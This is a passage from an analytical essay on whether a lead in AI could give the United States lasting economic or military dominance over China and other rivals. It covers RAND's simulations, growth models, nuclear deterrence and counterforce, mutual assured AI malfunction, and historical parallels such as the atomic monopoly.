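| 0.5 | 0.25 | The gap doubles about every 2 years |

Crossing the threshold does not by itself give the leader a decisive advantage. In the middle row, the lead compounds, but so slowly that the gap would take several US presidencies to double. In the last row, the follower would have only a few years to respond.

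A shortage of hardware changes the loop, because a country can deploy only as much AI as its chips can run. The leader then has to turn its higher income into more hardware, which allows more deployment, more learning and still more income. When capital moves quickly, the condition for this loop is

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly an income gap feeds into new hardware, and λh is the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself. Suppose λx is again −0.15 and λh is −0.25. If μ is 0.05, the gap grows only when β is above 0.6. If the leader doubles its reinvestment, so that μ is 0.10, the gap grows when β is above about 0.23. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader reinvests enough.

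In RAND's range for μ, 0.003 corresponds to putting an extra 0.3 per cent of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, and 0.1 to an extra 10 per cent, a wartime effort. With the decay rates above and the strongest learning RAND allows, the loop would require μ to exceed 0.033, or about 3.3 per cent of GDP. Rhodium expects America to invest $800 billion in data centres in 2026, roughly 2.5 per cent of its GDP. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the loop would take more investment than the present boom, though perhaps not much more.

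### What RAND's simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so RAND ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. It varied the length of the head start and whether capital moved quickly or slowly to the more productive economy. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years. The first number in each cell is for fast-moving capital and the second for slow.

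| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 / 23.6 | 33.8 / 37.6 | 45.8 / 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 / 22.2 | 27.0 / 33.0 | 52.8 / 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 34.4 | 56.6 / 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 / 20.2 | 16.4 / 21.4 | 62.0 / 58.4 |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely affected whether the gap closed. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to turn equal incomes into a 100-fold gap in 20 years. In the middle column's runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years.

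The table's figure of about 80 per cent depends on the inputs RAND chose, so it is not an estimate of how likely a lasting advantage is. RAND drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. In this model, any positive λx makes the technology gap widen by itself, as in an intelligence explosion, whatever the other numbers are. Positive values make up five-eighths of the range, so the choice of range alone guaranteed a growing gap in 62.5 per cent of the runs.

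In RAND's model, 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Another 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the development flywheel. About 1,500 runs must have had no intelligence explosion, so these 82 are only about 5 per cent of them. Ordinary business advantages therefore rarely produce overwhelming economic dominance within 20 years in the model.

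The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit for λx. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress would count towards the technology gap, and that rivals would fail to copy a quarter of the speed-up. These assumptions give a limit of about 0.5. He chose the last two fractions for simplicity, although how much rivals can copy is what the two sides disagree about.

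RAND also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and ability to expand infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

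| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Denial, without one | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, without one | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Acting earlier helped the follower, especially during an intelligence explosion, when strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. But China could not easily use denial against the United States, because denial depends on controlling the supply of advanced chips, over which Washington has far more influence than Beijing. China could restrict exports of batteries and other equipment that American data centres need, but RAND did not model such an embargo separately.

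The model makes the strong assumptions that AI can replace human workers in every task and always does what its operators want, that the strength of each feedback stays constant for 20 years, and that other countries form no alliances against the leader. RAND finds that a lead can still reinforce itself if AI replaces human labour only partly, although the effect is weaker while people remain important to production. It also notes that if copying got easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then. RAND leaves open whether such an economic advantage would bring political or military dominance.

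### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson makes a bolder economic argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this because a country could use its output to make more workers, in the form of computers and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

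A simple path of this kind is

Y = 1 / (T − t)

Y is output, t is the date, and T is the date when output would become infinite. On this path, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The table shows two economies on the same path, one a year behind the other.

| Years until the leader reaches T | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Time until the leader's output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
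| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 year |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 | 18 days |

The follower makes no mistakes and is never more than a year behind, yet it ends up with a tiny fraction of the leader's output. The leader's output becomes many times the follower's only when the leader's economy is doubling within weeks. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow growth that fast, since robots and factories could build copies of themselves.

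No economy can reach infinite output, so growth must eventually stop, and the follower could then catch up. Suppose land, energy or the laws of physics stop growth when output reaches 10. The leader gets there first and is briefly eleven times as large as the follower, but the follower reaches the same level a year later and the lead disappears. Davidson answers that the leader could use its temporary advantage to seize resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would stay ahead even after growth stopped. He is unsure whether one country could take more than its share.

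Trade is a more immediate problem for the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading in order to outgrow everyone else, the other countries could still trade among themselves, and their larger combined economy would grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. He thinks AI might bring the United States to that point, and points to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold, but if America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73 per cent.

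The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. As a bloc they could meet Davidson's condition today, but each ally would have to trust the others. Once a bloc with 51 per cent of world output has outgrown the rest of the world, a majority within it could outgrow its partners in the same way. A shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this. Either way, the alliance would dominate, and Washington would have to bargain with the other members.

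Cutting off trade would also hurt, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept that loss if its economy could recover within months or weeks, or might cut off trade more slowly to avoid it.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than the other objections. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can take apart its products, train models on the answers its AI gives, or steal its designs. He also expects most manufacturing after AGI arrives to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For instance, American AI systems might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Germany would then have those robots and the next generation they helped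 build. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban American companies from making some of their most profitable sales, and Chinese companies might make those sales instead. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying would become much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and be able to sell them or take them to a new job. The commenter believes that even a small country with a large enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks from inside laboratories, but rivals could still buy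 the products and study them, however secret the research was.

Copying can also be slow when nobody prevents it. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though the technologies of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached the whole world. This supports Davidson's argument as it applies to poor countries with few engineers, but it is much weaker evidence about China, which has already caught up in many industries and whose AI models trail America's by months.

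### Why wide use may matter more than the best model

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that invents a technology often isn't the one that gains the most power from it. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power because it spread machine tools and mass production through much more of its industry. In the 1980s, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States through its strength in electronics and memory chips, but American businesses in many industries made better use of computers.

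Ding attributes the difference largely to education. A country needs some brilliant inventors, but it also needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a factory, a hospital or a bank. If AI follows the same pattern, frontier laboratories may affect national power less than technical colleges and the millions of companies that decide whether to buy AI products.

RAND's equations allow for this outcome, but its simulations exclude it because the leader always starts at least level in technology, deployment and hardware. If China were behind in technology but ahead in deployment, the same flywheel could turn in its favour. With β = ρ = 0.2 and the decay rates used earlier, China would eventually pull ahead if its deployment lead were at least 1.13 times as large as America's technology lead. For instance, if better American technology made each unit of labour 20 per cent more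 productive, China would need to get about 23 per cent more effective labour from its wider use of AI. At those values, China would take decades to pull far ahead.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why AI takes so long to come into wide use. Developers first have to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first, because they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned factories around many small motors. Hospitals, courts and power companies also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can kill people or ruin them. If AI takes 20 years to spread through the economy, a seven-month lead in models is only 3 per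 cent of that period.

This argument is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI laboratories, which can use a new model the day they finish it without first persuading a regulator or a customer. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of the economy but automated research still greatly speeds up AI progress, the leader could have vastly better AI long before ordinary companies knew how to use it. Such a lead would matter first wherever a government could use it quickly, including in its armed forces.

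### Who uses AI more, America or China?

Whether the United States or China uses AI more depends on the kind of use. In a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users in June 2025, about 37 per cent of the population. The real difference is smaller than it looks, because the American figure leaves out children and older people. China still has far more users in total because it has about four times as many people.

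American companies seem to get more paid work out of AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much revenue as China's six leading AI companies. Cheap and open-weight Chinese models make the revenue gap larger than the gap in use. But when businesses pay tens of billions of dollars a year for a service, many must be using it for more than experiments.

China is well ahead in industrial robots. *World Robotics 2025*, from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. This is partly because China manufactures more. The gap is smaller relative to the workforce. In 2023 China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States had 295.

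Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and don't use anything like a frontier model, so they are weak evidence that China is ahead in using AI. But they show that Chinese companies can automate on a huge scale, and they give China engineers, suppliers and factory floors that it could use to test AI-controlled robots, which Davidson's growth argument depends on. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also calls for wider use of AI, with agents and smart devices reaching more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027.

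Ding has nevertheless argued that China is worse at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. He thinks people who look only at its best laboratories and companies overrate its long-term prospects. The writer Dan Wang is more worried about the United States. In a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, he says he is sceptical of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, not of AI itself. He wants the United States to expand its electricity supply, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. He warns that otherwise China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

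### An AI world with two leaders

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, expects the United States and China to lead in different parts of AI, which he calls an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity (*The Myth of the AI Race*, Foreign Affairs, 2026). American companies would keep the best models and sell the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl argues that an advantage in one of these areas doesn't automatically carry over to the others. He thinks the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China makes this split more likely.

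Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND had already divided the contest into at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. These include the races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use. A government that puts all its effort into innovation could win that race and lose the others.

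Kahl's forecast fits present conditions well. Chinese models are months behind, many customers hardly notice the difference, and neither country leads in everything. The forecast is weakest on automated research. In RAND's simulations, almost all the runs with a 100-fold gap involved an intelligence explosion, and once that began, spreading cheaper products abroad would have done little to close the gap. The two countries could share the lead for decades if the productivity gain estimated by Cunningham and colleagues stays below their threshold. If it rises well above 15 per cent while China is still short of chips for experiments, the American lead in models could become large enough to outweigh China's advantage in factories.

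## Could a leading state override nuclear-armed rivals?

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that even a very large AI lead would not let one state dominate another that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. RAND's simulations treated a smaller gap, a hundredfold difference in income, as overwhelming dominance.

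Cold War theorists such as Thomas Schelling argued that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run the greater risk. By this reasoning, a leading state can press its rival over trade, but if it threatens the rival's territory or the survival of the rival's government, the rival may destroy its cities. Although the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, the United States still has to respect that limit.

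Nuclear weapons are therefore the hardest test of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The United States would have to disarm Russia, China and North Korea together, since an attack on one would put the others on alert.

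Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a leading state override nuclear-armed rivals. Amadori and colleagues quote him as writing that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons before launch, cutting the links between leaders and their weapons, and shooting down the missiles. They expect AI to help with all three but doubt that it would help enough.

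### How certain would an attacker have to be?

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰. For that chance to reach 95 per cent,

p = 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.9997

so the attacker must destroy each warhead with a probability of about 99.97 per cent. The table shows how quickly the odds worsen below that.

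| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.97% | 0.05 | 95% |

China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. For an arsenal of that size, the required probability is about 99.99 per cent.

Independence means that the fate of one warhead doesn't change the odds for the next. Real warheads share submarines, silos and communications, so their fates are linked. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200. If a rival kept its whole arsenal on one submarine, an attacker would need only a 95 per cent chance of sinking it to have the same chance of destroying every warhead. But a failed attack would leave all 200 ready to fire. The attacker's mistakes can also be linked.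 If there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of decoy fools its sensors, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90 per cent, however accurate its missiles are.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists of deterrence think it does, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which holds that planning to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. On that view, AI could strengthen American threats well before it made a perfect strike possible, though a president would still have to decide which goals justified risking the loss of two cities.

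### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for sound, but modern submarines are very quiet and shipping is making the ocean noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could combine many faint signals to detect a submarine, such as sonar, the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull and the slight wake that satellite radar can sometimes pick up. Underwater drones could then follow it. But a navy would need an enormous number of drones to watch even part of the ocean, and most have short endurance and struggle to communicate without revealing themselves. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own forces can remove foreign sensors. A defender can also jam the sensors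 or mislead them by playing submarine recordings underwater. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

The Cold War partly supports the other side. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack.

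Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because American satellites and listening posts probably collect far more data than analysts can examine. A better estimate of each truck's position would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard. But the defender can cheaply hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI. A defender that also has good AI can use it to plan deceptions. For this reason, the RAND researcher Edward Geist calls AI a potential "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

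### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. The American command system alone has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they may survive even a direct nuclear hit. The attacker could not test its malware on the real networks, because a test, if discovered, might look like the start of a war.

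Silencing the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. A cyberattack might still delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to strike the weapons themselves.

Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. Warheads from Russia or China would arrive in less than half an hour, travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound alongside cheap decoys. AI could improve tracking and help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, and rivals could falsify that data during their own missile tests. Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion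 over 20 years.

A state could combine a first strike with missile defence. If the strike destroyed 98 per cent of a rival's 200 warheads, four would survive on average. For a 95 per cent chance that none of the four got through, the defence would need a nearly 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

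### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

The most detailed reply to the sceptics is Pimpale (2026), *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which argues that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defending country loses the spending contest even if its interceptors work. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leading country's cost of developing and building military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford satellites and drones to track submarines, more precise missiles and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

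Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of this work for nothing, total costs would fall only by half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects large savings in production too, since part of the price of components pays for engineers. For example, a device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings are plausible for electronics but less so for fuel, metal and launch sites.

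His interceptor example needs a still larger saving, a hundredfold drop in price from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold drop, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile it has to stop, and decoys would still favour the side that launched the missile. A much richer country might accept equal costs and outspend its rival.

Pimpale also thinks better accuracy would weaken the moral barrier to a nuclear attack. He estimates that a disarming strike with smaller warheads and little fallout might kill tens of thousands of people instead of the tens of millions that planners once expected. The president would still have to risk the country on a plan that no one could fully rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported complete certainty about where every Chinese weapon was.

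The dispute is largely about whether rivals would have time to respond. They would see thousands of new satellites and have years to react. Software that gets more out of existing intelligence data could improve without anyone abroad noticing, which Winter-Levy thinks could create a dangerous period. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which automated military research puts America years, decades or even centuries ahead before its rivals can repair their deterrents.

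Fixing weaknesses in a nuclear deterrent takes a long time. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers with ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out that the first of America's new missile submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They are worried about the American deterrent, but Chinese and Russian planners could face the same problem. They favor preparing many different means of retaliation so that no single breakthrough defeats them all, though they admit that this could start an arms race. The leading state's armed forces would also need time to test and deploy whatever its AI invented.

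Pimpale has shown that cost may not always stop a leading state from overriding nuclear-armed rivals. But the sceptics have the better case that the United States could not do so with its present lead of months.

### A lead over today's AI is not a lead over a close rival

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that the military advantage a state gains from AI depends on how far its rivals' AI lags behind. If capability is numbered in levels, AI at level 30 might give its owner complete superiority over a country at level 15 but very little over one at level 29. There may be no single level at which the first state to arrive wins. People often picture superintelligence facing today's armed forces, but the rival could have AI that is only slightly worse.

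The size of the lead matters for each of the methods above. If China reached the same level seven months after the United States, it could use its own AI to design decoys and repair software flaws, probably before America had finished launching its satellites. An intelligence explosion could turn seven months into a much larger gap, which would weaken this argument and strengthen Aschenbrenner's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it an open question whether anyone could get far enough ahead.

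They argue more broadly that racing, which they define as putting speed ahead of everything else in AI development, is against a country's own interest. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI could bring domination, then set out its risks, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

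Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice of whether to race as a game. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing might give each country 2 points if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each 1 because of the risks. Each country still scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so the case against racing depends on their further claim that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

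If the rival copies your choice with probability q, racing brings 4 − 3q points on average and holding back brings 3q, so holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. If a mutual race were worth 2 points, the threshold would be four-fifths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the points only as a ranking, so the exact thresholds matter little. But the calculation shows why they put so much effort into ways of influencing the rival.

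### Pressure short of war

A leading state could use its AI advantage to pressure a rival without targeting its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might create forms of power that bypass nuclear deterrence. But he describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed", and calls that description generous.

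The United States could hurt China by withholding chips, cloud services and its best models, but it can't recall the chips and open-weight models already in Chinese data centres and on Chinese computers. A threat to cut off supplies also stops working once Washington carries it out, because the target then has nothing more to lose by refusing.

China can respond in kind, and in late 2025 neither country could impose its terms on the other. That October, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks it suspended the controls for a year under a deal in which Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export rule.

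Cyberattacks could do more damage, especially if AI found flaws faster than defenders could fix them. But an attack large enough to force a major concession might look like preparation for war, particularly if it affected networks that also serve nuclear forces.

Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. If a country's businesses and public services ran on American AI, Washington could demand changes to the country's trade policy or its relations with China in return for continued access. Chinese open-weight models give such countries a weaker alternative. An AI lead may therefore give the United States more power over its allies and customers than over China.

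### What rivals could do first

Rivals can act before the leader finishes developing its AI, and their easiest option is to steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security for AI laboratories. A laboratory at the top level can withstand the most determined operations by a capable state. Most observers put the laboratories at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take much more than a few months.

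A rival could also corrupt training data, tamper with equipment or damage a data centre from within, but sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later enriched far more uranium.

Military attacks on data centres have already happened. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) recounts that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. Iran later threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates, but did not attack it. Cheap drones can evidently reach expensive computers in the Gulf. Attacking data centres in Texas or Tennessee would be harder and would invite a far more dangerous response.

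China could instead put pressure on Taiwan to slow the supply of new chips.

Rivals could also work together. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states join forces against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. Russia has experience that China lacks in building quiet submarines, and in 2019 Vladimir Putin said Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. If both came to fear an American first strike, they would have good reason to share more.

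### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang turn the threat of sabotage into a theory of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence to provoke rivals into disabling its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. The theory needs five premises:

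1. Rivals regard another state's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether that state keeps control of it or not.
2. They can see the attempt coming in time.
3. They can stop it, starting with covert sabotage and going as far as missile strikes on data centres.
4. They would sooner risk war than let it succeed.
5. The leading state knows all this and holds back, or at least accepts sabotage without starting a larger war.

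A small lead may never threaten rivals' survival. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, so reaching it a week before China would not automatically make America supreme. Rivals therefore have no clear line to defend. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but two intelligence agencies could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was a dangerous step or an ordinary product. A rival might attack over a false alarm, or wait for better evidence until it was too late.

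Rivals might also fail to notice an intelligence explosion. Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling towers and substations, as Epoch AI's images of Horinger do, but not what its chips are computing. If better algorithms drove the explosion, the data centres involved could look the same as they had for a year. Spies might discover it, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want more transparency so that rivals don't have to guess. But transparency would also make it easier to copy the leader's methods or choose targets.

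A rival may also be unable to stop the project. American computing power is spread over many sites, and a developer can keep copies of its model at several of them. The rival might have to attack repeatedly, gaining only a few months each time.

MAIM differs most from its Cold War model on escalation. Mutual assured destruction requires a state to fire only after the enemy has attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, against a country that has only trained a model, and then hope that the victim shows restraint. Hendrycks and his co-authors try to limit the danger by having states agree on steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities. Their plan works reasonably well for covert sabotage but not for a missile strike on American soil, which no president could easily treat as routine deterrence.

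*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to win the AI race: either nuclear deterrence survives, and the winner does not rule the world, or it fails, and everyone is in danger. If China trusts its submarines and mobile missiles to deter the United States, it has less reason to bomb American data centres. The threat of such sabotage, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is therefore most relevant when China doubts its nuclear deterrent, which is also when a crisis would be hardest to control.

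### Could America promise not to use its advantage?

The United States could try to remove the motive for an attack by promising to leave its rivals alone. But it would make that promise while it was still vulnerable, and could break it once it no longer was. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid, even if neither misunderstands the other.

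Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study what Washington could do about it. They note that a rival would face three uncertainties: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether America is about to get one, and whether America would use it to destroy the rival's independence. A simple model shows how much these doubts matter. Let π be the chance that all three answers are yes, s the chance that a preventive attack would stop the American project, and w the chance that the attack would lead to a war that destroys the rival. If the rival cares only about survival, it gains from attacking when

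w < πs / (1 − π + πs)

Suppose an attack has an even chance of stopping the project. If the rival gives each of the three answers a probability of 90 per cent, π is 0.73, and it would accept a risk of ruin of up to 57 per cent. If it gives them 30, 50 and 30 per cent, π is 0.045, and it would accept a risk of only about 2 per cent. Halving its fear of American intentions would then lower that to about 1 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they support Patell and Guest's view that imperfect reassurance can still prevent a war. Experts differ widely on how likely a preventive war is.

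Words alone would do little to reassure anyone, so Patell and Guest look for signals that an aggressive government would lose too much by faking. Money spent in advance does not meet this standard, because an America that planned to dominate the world would gladly spend whatever kept its rivals quiet until it was ready. The government has to suffer a loss if it breaks its promise, and that loss must still hurt a country that AI may have made vastly richer. The table lists some of the measures they examine.

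| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | A dominant country might not care |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules for AI models | The models would refuse to help subjugate another state | Refusals are unreliable, and rivals can't rule out secret models |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | The president would find it harder to act alone | Congress might approve, or the law might have gaps |
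| American chips held in another country | The host could destroy them if America broke its word | America might seize them first |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | They would be useless for a first strike | The technology is speculative |

The details are hard to get right. A 2014 war-powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Keeping chips abroad is more promising because American companies could keep using them remotely in peacetime. But it would give another government control over some of America's most valuable machines, which Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept today.

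They conclude that no single measure would be enough. If rivals were certain that America was about to gain overwhelming power, even a combination of measures might fail without technical breakthroughs. They think restraint has a better chance under the more realistic assumption that rivals are uncertain, partly because America would not have to promise it for ever. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years only has to believe that America will hold back until then. But it would have to trust the next president as well as the current one, because a new president could have different intentions.

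## Did the atomic monopoly give the United States lasting control?

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No rival yet had a nuclear second strike, the main obstacle to dominance through AI. But in those four years the Soviet Union brought Eastern Europe under Communist rule and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months, and Mao's Communists came close to winning the civil war in China. The failure of a complete monopoly to prevent this may suggest that a lead of a few months in AI would be even less likely to bring control, but that depends on why the monopoly achieved so little.

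### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the period. The table compares the official figures, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), with the higher estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| End of year | Bombs, official figure | Bombs, NRDC | Total explosive power, official figure (kilotons) |
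|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

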